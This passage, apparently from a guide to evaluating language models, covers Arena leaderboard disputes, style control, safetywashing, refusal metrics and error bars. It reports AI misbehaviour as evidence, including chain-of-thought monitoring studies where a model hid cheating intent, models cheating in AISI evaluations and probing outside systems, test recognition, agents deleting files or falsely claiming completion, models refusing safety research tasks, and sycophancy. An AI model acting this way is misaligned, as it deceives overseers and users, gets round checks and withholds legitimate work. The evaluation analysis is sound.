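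Suppose a new version leads the old one by 40 points, its answers are one standard deviation longer, and the weight on length is 0.15. Length then accounts for 0.15 × 173.7, or about 26 points, and the style-controlled lead is about 14 points.

LMSYS, the research group then running the site, introduced the correction in *Does style matter?* (2024). It wanted to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. Controlling for length and markdown (the codes that produce headings, bold text and lists) changed the ranking, and LMSYS concluded that style has a strong effect. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added controls for emoji counts and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*.

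Style control can only adjust for the features it measures. Arena acknowledges that the analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go together with better answers. If so, adjusting for tone removes some real quality, as adjusting for length can. The use of style control also varies between leaderboards. In August 2025, LMArena switched the search leaderboard back to the rating model without style control because style had different effects there. A reader should check whether a quoted rating includes style control and compare the gap between models with and without it.

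### What the audit found

Singh and colleagues combined data on about 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, so they have an interest in the outcome but also had access to data that outsiders lack.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly found that developers could privately test several variants at once on Chatbot Arena, see the scores and publish only the best. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected 5,864 match-ups from the site and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 unreleased models on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and another 16 on the image leaderboard to Meta. They found none from academic laboratories. The attributions rest on the models' own answers, so a few may be wrong.

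They also found that models from some companies appeared in far more match-ups than models from others. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's sampled match-ups, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. These maximums come from only 100 to 200 match-ups a day, and a company with more models has more chances of a high maximum. The comparison therefore has a mild form of the selection problem that they criticise, though chance is very unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

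Companies whose models are shown to voters more often receive more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. The data is useful partly because voters repeat requests. Of the requests that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

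To test how much training on Arena data helps, the researchers tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Arena-Hard, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

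The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the knowledge test, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues read this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. It may be a milder effect of practice on the kind of request that Arena's visitors make. Tuning on conversations would not be expected to improve multiple-choice knowledge, so the MMLU result is weak evidence of whether the model got better at other open-ended requests. A better test would have used a second set of open-ended requests, from people who don't use Arena.

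The last charge concerns retired models. Arena listed 47 models as retired, but 205 of the 243 had almost stopped appearing. This can distort ratings if the requests change after a model leaves, because its results then come from a different mix of requests than later results do. The mix did change on Arena, where non-English requests rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models and two types of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order. However, the simulated models had extreme strengths and weaknesses, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure its size on the real site.

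### Picking the best of several variants

Private testing can produce a false gain even if nobody cheats. Suppose a developer submits ten equally good variants, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, which corresponds to about 1,200 votes. On average, the highest of ten independent, normally distributed scores is 1.54 standard deviations above the true level, so the top variant's rating will be about 15 points too high.

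| Variants tested | Standard deviations above the true level | False gain, standard error of 10 | False gain after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 | 9.8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 | 14.3 |

A false gain of 15 points raises a model's expected share of votes only from 50% to about 52%, which no user would notice, but it can still move the model above several other models on a crowded leaderboard.

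Rating the winner only on new votes removes the bias. The luck that made it the winner doesn't carry over, so its new rating will on average equal its true level. If Arena instead pooled 1,200 old votes with 2,000 new ones, the winner would keep 1,200/3,200 of its false gain, or nearly 6 points.

Real variants are rarely equal, and this changes the picture. Let σ be the standard deviation of the variants' true ratings, s the standard error of each measured rating, and c the number of standard deviations from the table. The winner's expected lead over an average variant is then

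total lead = c × √(σ² + s²)

of which the false part is c × s² / √(σ² + s²).

With 50 variants, σ = 20 and s = 6.3, the total lead is about 47 points. About 43 of those points would remain with new voters, and the other 4 come from luck. (Singh and colleagues give 56 points, using an approximation that overestimates the lead.) When the variants differ more, a developer gains more from testing many of them, and luck accounts for a smaller share of the gain.

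*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena, makes a similar distinction and adds that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. That is a fair defence from the users' point of view. But a company that tries 50 variants has an advantage over one that submits a single model, and readers may attribute the difference to better training. Voters may also have preferred the winning variant for its style.

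Singh and colleagues submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model to the real site twice under different names. It got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The margin of error on that difference is about 30 points, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise. Two different versions of a 32-billion-parameter model scored 1059 and 1097. That 38-point gap just exceeds its margin of error of about 34 points, so it is weak evidence that variants can differ noticeably.

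### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for download and advertised a rating that put it second on the leaderboard. The rating belonged to a different model, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had customised for conversation. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when the site later tested it.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes LMArena's response. The site said the listed model was customised, published more than 2,000 of the model's match-ups so people could read the answers, and promised to update its policies so that "this confusion doesn't occur in the future".

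Selection among equal variants can't explain a fall of 30 places. The two versions came from the same model family but evidently differed in ways that voters cared about a great deal. This is probably the clearest public example of how far tuning for votes can move a model's rank. The higher rank doesn't show that the experimental version was more accurate or capable, and people who relied on that rank couldn't download that version.

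### Arena's reply and what has changed

Arena published a reply to the audit, welcoming some of the recommendations and disputing most of the charges.

| Charge | Arena's reply | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A few companies had an unstated privilege to test privately | The policy had been public since March 2024, and any developer could take part | Whether everyone knew that they could test several variants at once |
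| Testing many variants can add about 100 points | The effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and fades with new votes | How much real variants differ |
| Identical models received different ratings | The confidence intervals overlap | Very little |
| Open models receive too little data | Open models account for 40.9%, not 8.8% | Whether the shares are fair |
| Arena data more than doubles the win rate | The test used Arena-Hard, which has no human votes | The size of the effect on human votes |

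On the first charge, nobody disputes that private testing was common. LMArena counted more than 300 pre-release tests by spring 2025. In its reply, LMArena pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere that year, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also promised to state "explicitly" that all developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier wording left this unclear.

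The strength of the second charge depends on which version of the claim one reads. The 100-point figure came from a simulation whose result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, as Arena objected. The main text of the paper now gives about 50 points for 20 variants, while its summary of findings still gives about 100 points for 10. For equally good variants, the two sides' estimates are close. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes, Arena's simulation gives 11 points, the exact calculation 14, and the paper's approximation 18. Arena would have to publish the private scores to settle the rest of the dispute.

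The disagreement over open models is mostly about definitions. The 8.8% figure counts only fully open-source models. Adding models with downloadable weights brings the audit's total to 38.6%, close to Arena's 40.9%. Arena also confirms that it shows the best models more often, and says it does this for user experience.

Arena is right that the training experiment didn't involve human votes. Singh and colleagues used a judge in place of voters, so the result is evidence about Arena only to the extent that the judge's verdicts match those of voters for these particular models.

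Arena has since changed several rules. In its reply, it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. In September 2025, LMArena introduced a "preliminary" tag for every model that had first been tested anonymously. Under the current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the tag stays until there are "enough fresh votes". The policy doesn't give a number or specify whether the final rating excludes the earlier votes. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. A developer that wants a score listed before a model's release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the score if they turn out to differ.

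Arena has not adopted the two reforms that would have done most against selection. Singh and colleagues asked for every tested variant's score to be made public and for a limit on how many variants can be tested at a time, for example three. Under the current policy, developers still receive private results, may withdraw a variant, and can test as many variants as the site has capacity for. Arena guarantees only that at least 20% of match-ups will be between publicly available models.

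### Who pays for the leaderboard

Arena is now a sizeable business. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives developers and other companies detailed analysis based on its users' feedback. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the service had reached 100 million dollars in annualised revenue by June 2026. That figure projects recent sales over a full year, and customers pay by use, so the income may not recur. In October 2026 investors put another 200 million dollars into Arena at a valuation of 3.1 billion, up from 1.7 billion in January (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). At the same time, Arena released an Alignment Index, which the next section discusses.

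Arena has a conflict of interest, as the headline of TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* makes plain. It earns money from developers whose products it ranks, and a customer that does badly might take its business elsewhere. Selling detailed feedback could also widen the data gap that the audit described, because developers that buy it learn more about what voters like.

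Arena's founders answer with what they call "structural neutrality", and the company has promised neutral evaluations since its first funding round. Its published ranking code and partial vote data are easier to check. Outsiders can use them to recompute ratings, which helps guard against altered scores on the public part of the data. This safeguard doesn't cover private tests, which Singh and colleagues found missing from the released data. Their audit found unequal access, not falsified votes, and it predates the paid service. An independent auditor with access to all the votes, including the private ones, could provide much better evidence about Arena's neutrality than the company's promise does.

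Arena has also defended tuning for votes in general, and The Decoder quotes its view that helping models to "optimize for millions of people's preferences" is positive. That view is right if the claim is that Arena's voters prefer the model's answers, but other people may not share their tastes. Singh and colleagues note that Arena's users lean towards developers and that one sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none mentioning Chaucer.

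### Questions to ask of any rank

- **How large is the lead in expected votes?** A jump of ten places can mean a change from 50% to 52%.
- **How many votes does each model have?** Arena may list a model after 1,000. With 1,000 votes each, the margin on the difference between two evenly matched models is about 30 points.
- **Do both ratings come from the same leaderboard on the same day?** Ratings from different dates may reflect different methods, opponents and requests.
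- **Does the lead survive style control?** If it disappears, the tuning probably changed presentation more than content.
- **How many variants did the developer test, and what did the others score?** Without an answer, treat a lead of 10 to 20 points as unproven until the model has a rating from new votes alone.
- **Can users get the model that earned the rank?** Check the exact version, the reasoning setting and any system prompt (standing instructions that the developer adds). According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), the entries for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November were both for "Max" versions, which may not be what a user gets by default.
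- **Did the developer train on Arena conversations?** If so, look for a preference test with requests from somewhere else.
- **Do the voters resemble the people who will use the model?** Ratings for a single language or occupation may fit better than the overall rating, but they rest on fewer votes.

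## Measuring safety separately from capability

High ratings from voters or judges don't show that a model is safe, and neither do many tests with "safety" in their name. These scores often rise simply because a model has become more capable. Greater capability can reduce accidental harm, but it also makes a model more useful to someone who wants to commit fraud or write malware. A claim that tuning made a model safer therefore needs evidence of a change that greater capability alone would not have produced.

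### The capabilities correlation

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmarks follow general capability. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, in a matrix B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Rescale every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
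2. Find the first principal component, which is the set of weights w that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible (with the squared weights adding up to 1).
3. Give each model i a capability score, the weighted total Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ wⱼ.
4. Rank the models by capability score and by a safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer. The correlation between the two rankings is the benchmark's capabilities correlation.

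The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' scores, so a single number summarises their capability fairly well. Some of the correlations were:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | A judge model's approval | 78.7% |
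| BBQ, when the text gives the answer | Correct answers about social groups | 76.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Votes from the public | 62.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| BBQ, when the text leaves the answer open | Not falling back on stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −87.5% |

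Ren and colleagues compare these values with 67.5%, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks. That baseline is a little low, because a benchmark used to compute the capability score will correlate more strongly with the score than with another single benchmark. The 70.8% figure implies that a capability benchmark typically correlates with the score at about √0.708, or 84%. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA behave like capability tests and MT-Bench nearly does, while Chatbot Arena also reflects something else. With 26 models, the 95% interval around Arena's 62% would run from about 31% to 81%, so its exact correlation is uncertain.

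The two BBQ rows show that a benchmark's name can reveal little about what it measures. BBQ makes up much of SOS-Bench's safety score, and half of BBQ's design is a reading test that more capable models pass more often. The sycophancy row is more worrying because more capable chat models more often told users what they wanted to hear.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, but a more recent result is similar. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours, such as staying honest under pressure. One general factor explained 60.2% of the variation, and among 19 of the models it correlated at 0.72 with Epoch AI's capability index. This means the factor and the index share 52% of their variance, so they conclude that capability leaves nearly half of the factor's variance unexplained. With only 19 models, though, the shared variance could plausibly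 be anywhere from 16% to 78%. They also cite MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy, whose makers found no correlation between honesty and capability. Whether a safety score correlates with capability still seems to depend on the benchmark.

### Comparing one model before and after tuning

A correlation across models is weak evidence of what one tuning step did. TruthfulQA's 81% correlation with capability means that large, heavily trained models tend to score well on it, but a developer could still raise a model's score by 15 points without changing its capability. Random numbers would have a correlation near zero, so a low correlation does not make a benchmark a good test of safety either, as Ren and colleagues point out.

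Their results on calibration show what a before-and-after comparison has to control for. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. If a(c) is the model's accuracy when its confidence is c, then

Brier score = E[ (a(c) − c)² ] + E[ a(c) · (1 − a(c)) ]

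The first term of the Brier score measures calibration, and the second shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for the square root of the calibration term alone.

Suppose a base model is right half the time and always states 50% confidence. Its Brier score is 0.25, none of which comes from miscalibration. After tuning, it is right 90% of the time and always states 100% confidence, so its score is 0.10, of which 0.01 comes from miscalibration. The Brier score has improved even though the model has become overconfident. Something like this may happen in practice, since Ren and colleagues found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models.

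They considered asking researchers to hold the model constant when testing safety methods, but thought that later work would ignore such a norm. This is a good argument for building benchmarks that control for capability automatically. It doesn't affect someone checking a single published gain, who can simply test the same model before and after tuning and record the capability score each time. A rough correction is

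adjusted safety gain = ΔS − k × ΔC

where ΔS is the change in the safety score, ΔC is the change in the capability score, and k is the number of points by which the safety score rises per unit of capability across a set of reference models. If a safety score rises by 10 points, capability rises by 1.5 units and k is 4, then capability accounts for 6 points and 4 remain.

Subtracting the safety gain predicted from a model's capability may subtract too much. Companies that spend heavily on capability also tend to spend heavily on safety training, so the prediction may include the effects of that training. A control run avoids this problem. The developer tunes two copies of the same base model in the same way, but leaves the safety examples out of one. If the two copies then have equal capability scores, the difference in their safety scores comes from the safety examples, apart from chance.

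### Pairing harmful requests with harmless lookalikes

The most common safety measure is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. On its own it is nearly useless, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. For this reason, *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines the rate of refusing harmful requests with the rate of answering harmless requests of the same type, giving more weight to the first. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement.

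The weights in a combined score can determine whether tuning appears to help. In an invented example, a tester has a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones that look similar, such as asking how to kill a frozen computer process.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Lookalikes refused | Score, equal weights | Score, three-quarters weight on refusals | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 80% | 10% | 85.0 | 82.5 | 2.12 |
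| Version A | 95% | 40% | 77.5 | 86.3 | 1.90 |
| Version B | 88% | 8% | 90.0 | 89.0 | 2.58 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 50.0 | 75.0 | – |

Version A looks worse than the original with equal weights and better when refusals get more than two-thirds of the weight. The last column explains why. It comes from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the willingness to say yes:

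d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of lookalikes refused)

where z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Version A's d′ is lower than the original's, so the tuning made the model more willing to refuse and slightly worse at recognising harm. Version B really is better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

The number of wrong refusals for each harmful answer stopped also depends on how common each kind of request is. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and 20 are harmless lookalikes, version A stops 0.15 more harmful answers per 1,000 requests than the original and wrongly refuses 6 more harmless ones. That is 40 more wrong refusals for each extra harmful answer it stops. This ratio may be acceptable for questions about nerve agents, but few people would accept it for questions about passwords.

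When a commercial service refuses a request, the refusal may come from a separate safety filter and not from the model itself. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety filters. This realistically reflects what a determined attacker would face, but to measure the effect of tuning, a tester needs to run both models with the same filters or with none.

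### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

Many companies take a model that already has safety training and tune it further for their own purposes. Earlier work by Qi and colleagues had found that this can weaken the model's refusals even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, looked for the cause by tuning three chat models on harmless datasets. They then asked each model 5,000 plainly harmful questions and another 5,000 that included a jailbreak, and a judge model counted the unsafe answers (in percent):

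| Training data | Llama-3, plain | Llama-3, jailbreak | Mistral, plain | Mistral, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 36.7 | 16.0 | 93.8 |
| Singaporean culture | 4.1 | 29.0 | 21.7 | 92.8 |
| Medical advice | 15.3 | 95.8 | 41.2 | 98.0 |
| Python code | 4.3 | 73.4 | 29.8 | 99.2 |
| Science and technology | 3.7 | 57.3 | 46.7 | 98.2 |

After training on Python code, Llama-3 was as safe as before on plain questions and gave twice as many unsafe answers to jailbreaks. A company that tested only plain questions would have missed the damage. With Mistral, a company would have missed it by testing only jailbreaks, because almost all of them already worked before tuning and only the answers to plain questions could get much worse.

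The format of the training answers had a large effect on safety. When another model rewrote the medical answers as itemised lists without changing their meaning, Llama-3's unsafe answers to plain questions fell from 15.3% to 4.5%. The Singaporean dataset was protected differently, by phrases such as "as an AI" in thousands of its answers. When trained on a reformatted version of this dataset, Llama-3 gave 3.1% unsafe answers with those phrases and 39.3% without them. Li and colleagues think the phrases evoke the identity the model learned in safety training. The phrases may also make refusals more likely directly, because chat models often begin a refusal with the same words.

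Both question sets contain only harmful requests, so some of the "protected" models may just refuse more requests of every kind. But a rise from 37% to 96% is far too large to be noise, and the data that caused it would have passed any content filter.

### Two cases in which the visible measure improved

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

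The model's scores on OpenAI's offline tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model. A preference score could not have caught the problem, because people tend to like agreement. When a model is tuned on approval, its approval would rise whether it had become better or just more flattering.

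In OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model on coding tasks that it could sometimes pass by cheating, while a second model checked its written reasoning for signs of cheating. When they penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to hide the intention and still cheated at a significant rate. They advise against putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning, because this removes a useful source of evidence for monitoring.

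Counting only the cheating a model openly discusses can be misleading. Suppose a model cheats on 20 of 100 tasks and openly discusses it in 18 of them. After training with a penalty for openly discussed cheating, it cheats on 15 and discusses it in 5. Openly discussed cheating has fallen by 72%, but total cheating has fallen by only 25%, and hidden cases have risen from 2 to 10.

### Tests that a model recognises

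A behavioural test assumes that the model acts in the test as it would in use. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute examined this assumption in *Investigating models for misalignment*. They simulated a coding agent (a model that can run commands and edit files) inside an AI company and gave it chances to sabotage safety research. To check how realistic the simulation was, they also used it to run tasks from their own everyday use of Claude.

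The three Claude models couldn't reliably tell these everyday tasks from records of real use, so the simulated environment was convincing. The sabotage tests were less convincing, because the models could still tell them from ordinary work when asked, apparently because of the tasks themselves. None of the models attempted sabotage, although two often refused to help with certain safety research tasks. The lack of sabotage is still some evidence of good behaviour, since a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about this unprompted. But it is weaker evidence than the same result from a test the models couldn't recognise.

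Recognition can also create a false gain from tuning. Let r be the chance that a model recognises a test, u its rate of bad behaviour when it doesn't, and v its rate when it does. Then

measured rate = r × v + (1 − r) × u

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time in real use but never when it recognises a test. If tuning raises the share of tests it recognises from 20% to 70%, its measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 8% to 3%, while its rate in real use stays at 10%. A tester can check for this by estimating the share of tests the model recognises before and after tuning, for instance by asking both versions to sort test transcripts from real ones.

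### Tests in which models cheat

Models sometimes pass a test by breaking its rules. In July 2026 AISI reported this problem in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. Each task has rules about what the model may attack, and AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any action outside those rules as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions and probing the test software for the answer.

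Every model tried to cheat in some attempts. A monitoring model counted these cases and can miss some, so the measured rates are lower bounds. In one test, a set-up mistake had made the task impossible, and the model being tested wrote code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems, which set off a security alert.

When asked about their conduct, the models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the attempts. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

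AISI saw no clear relationship between capability and the rate of cheating, and suspects that training methods matter more. That makes the rate a promising safety measure, since it doesn't just track capability. But successful cheating also inflates capability scores. It affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, so badly that AISI cites it as a warning. AISI's staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result. If ΔC is inflated, the correction for capability would subtract too much from the safety gain.

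The cheating rates may already be out of date. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Before treating such a fall as better behaviour, testers should check whether the newer models have just become better at recognising tests or hiding what they do.

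### Questionnaires and agents

Many safety benchmarks describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. One item in the TrustLLM benchmark casts the model as a babysitter and offers a choice between exposing the child to something lethal and keeping it safe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers don't predict how the same model acts once it has tools. They point to four differences:

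- **Input.** A questionnaire states the morally important fact in a sentence or two. An agent may have to notice it in one email among chat messages, files and a fire safety policy.
- **Output.** The questionnaire offers a few ready-made options, while an agent builds its own plan from small steps that each look harmless.
- **Interaction.** A questionnaire ends after one answer, but an agent adapts to what happens next.
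- **Processing.** The software around an agent gives it memory and prompts it to plan.

Some of the evidence, such as the finding that tools make models more accurate, is about capability and is of little use for judging safety. The best evidence comes from testing the same models in chat and in agent tasks. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents, without any jailbreak. After MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard RLHF to a misaligned model, it appeared aligned in chat tests but not in agent tasks, so the measured safety gain depended on the kind of test.

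These results show that questionnaires can mismeasure how safe a model is, but not that they rank models wrongly. If the safest model on a questionnaire were usually also the safest agent, a questionnaire would still be an easy way to compare two versions of a model. Settling this would require giving many models both kinds of test and correlating the results. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that the question is open and call their evidence preliminary. Until someone does that study, questionnaire scores are evidence only of how models answer, not of how they act.

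An agent test that Arena released in December 2026 shows that a model's refusal doesn't always match its actions. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena took 735 harmful requests from real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models in a sandbox with no internet access. On average the models complied in about 15% of runs, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. In 29.5% of cases, a model took some action before refusing. A test based only on the final message would count those cases as clean refusals.

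Over five tries, the average share of requests that succeeded at least once rose to 28.8%. If every request had the same 15% chance each time, the figure would be 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. The models must therefore comply repeatedly with some requests and keep refusing others, so the choice of requests strongly affects a test's score. The ranking covers only harmful requests and, like any other refusal test, needs to be paired with a set of harmless ones.

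### Behaviour over several turns

Petrova and Burden's benchmark is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire is. Its 904 scenarios put a model under pressure, often over several turns and sometimes with simulated tools. In one, a user presents a business plan with flawed finances and then mentions having been through a start-up accelerator. The model passes if it maintains its criticism and fails if it backs down because of the credential. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a pass.

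Some behaviours were much harder than others. Models averaged 4.65 on refusing harmful content, so a test suite made only of such requests would show little difference between them. They averaged 2.56 on protecting privacy, with individual models scoring from 1.22 to 5.00. Overall pass rates ranged from 42.8% for Mistral Large 3 to 90.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Even the three highest-scoring models had their lowest scores on robustness, which covers jailbreaks and similar attacks.

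To check the judge, the researchers had five people rate each of 50 conversations. The judge's scores correlated well with the human averages (0.84). But when the judge and the humans named specific failures, their agreement was only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge's total scores are therefore more trustworthy than its explanations.

The single judge also makes the general factor harder to interpret. If Claude Opus 4.5 gives higher scores to a certain style of answer, models that use that style will score well on all 37 behaviours, much as judges' criteria merged in the SOS-Bench experiments. Petrova and Burden mention another possibility, that developers train for all these behaviours at once. In either case, a developer shouldn't assume that tuning for one behaviour will improve the rest. Self-preservation, for example, was almost unrelated to the general factor.

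To evaluate a claimed gain from tuning, it is useful to compare each behaviour before and after tuning, and to check the scores with a second judge from another company.

### Failures in real work

Arena, which earns money from the companies it ranks, has tried to avoid artificial tests by studying people's actual work with agents. Its Alignment Index, published in October 2026, measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims of completion. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions and placed GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the best. Some leading models still deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they had not.

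Real sessions have two clear advantages. People wanted the tasks done, and a model has no test to recognise. Assigning models to sessions at random would add a third, because the tasks would then differ between models only by chance, and a model wouldn't look bad merely because its users bring harder work. Arena does this for its general agent leaderboard and compares each model's average outcome with the average across all models.

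Several of the leaderboard's signals depend on users' reactions, such as whether they approve a finished task. Arena calls it "bluffing" when an agent presents incomplete work as complete although it could have admitted otherwise. A user who believes the agent may well approve the task, so approval can reward bluffing. Detecting bluffing requires comparing what the agent told the user with the record of what it did, for example by checking whether a test it reported as passing ever ran.

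Arena also reports that alignment is improving across generations of models. Newer generations are also more capable, so this is the same correlation that Ren and colleagues warned about, and it doesn't show that safety training caused the improvement. Greater capability could also raise the failure rate, because an agent that gives up early has few chances to delete the wrong file. A failure rate should therefore be reported with the rate of completed work, just as refusals should also be measured on harmless requests.

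Even 90,000 sessions are too few to measure rare failures. Split evenly, that is about 3,300 sessions per model. If 2% of a model's sessions contain a failure, the margin of error is about half a percentage point, which is small enough to compare most models. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 sessions, a model will have about three cases, and a version twice as safe could easily have just as many.

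## Testing whether a gain is real and reporting it

Most benchmarks have fewer items than the 3,300 sessions per model in Arena's study. A typical one has a few hundred to a few thousand, so a tester has to check whether a measured gain is larger than chance alone would produce. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's items as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error is then the typical amount the score would vary from one sample to another.

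### Comparing two models on the same items

For each item i, let dᵢ be the tuned model's score minus the comparison model's. If answers are simply right or wrong, dᵢ is 1 when only the tuned model is right, −1 when only the comparison model is right, and 0 otherwise. The gain is the average of these differences, d̄, and its standard error over n items is

SE = √( Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

Suppose a base model and its tuned version answer the same 500 questions:

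| | Tuned model right | Tuned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model right | 260 | 40 |
| Base model wrong | 60 | 140 |

The gain is (60 − 40) / 500, or 4 points. Its standard error is about 2.0 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 7.9.

Someone who has only the two published scores, 60% and 64%, must treat them as independent:

SE = √( 0.60 × 0.40 / 500 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 500 ) ≈ 3.1 points

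That interval runs from −2.0 to 10.0. Pairing helps because the two models mostly get the same questions right or wrong. Their results match on 400 of the 500 questions, and the paired calculation keeps that shared difficulty out of the error. Here, pairing improves precision as much as testing both models on 2.4 times as many questions would. Outsiders can do the calculation only if the developer publishes the result for every question.

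The 4-point gain is still borderline. In an exact test, the probability that 100 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40 is 5.7%. This puts the gain just outside the usual 5% threshold, while the other method puts it just inside, which is a good reason not to give the threshold much weight.

A tester can work out beforehand whether a benchmark is large enough. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, Miller's formula is

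n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

where v is the variance of the differences dᵢ. In his example, detecting a 3-point gain takes about 969 questions. With v at 0.2, as in the table above, 500 questions are enough for a gain of 5.6 points, while the 164 problems of HumanEval are enough only for one of about 10.

Statistically significant gains on small benchmarks also tend to be exaggerated. If the true gain is 4 points and the standard error is 2, the result will be significant about half the time, and those significant results will average 5.5 points. A developer who publishes only significant gains will therefore tend to overstate them, even if the test is otherwise sound.

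### Items that belong together

The formulas above assume that the items are independent. In many benchmarks they come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for the groups, using results from Anthropic's models:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE | SE allowing for groups |
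|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

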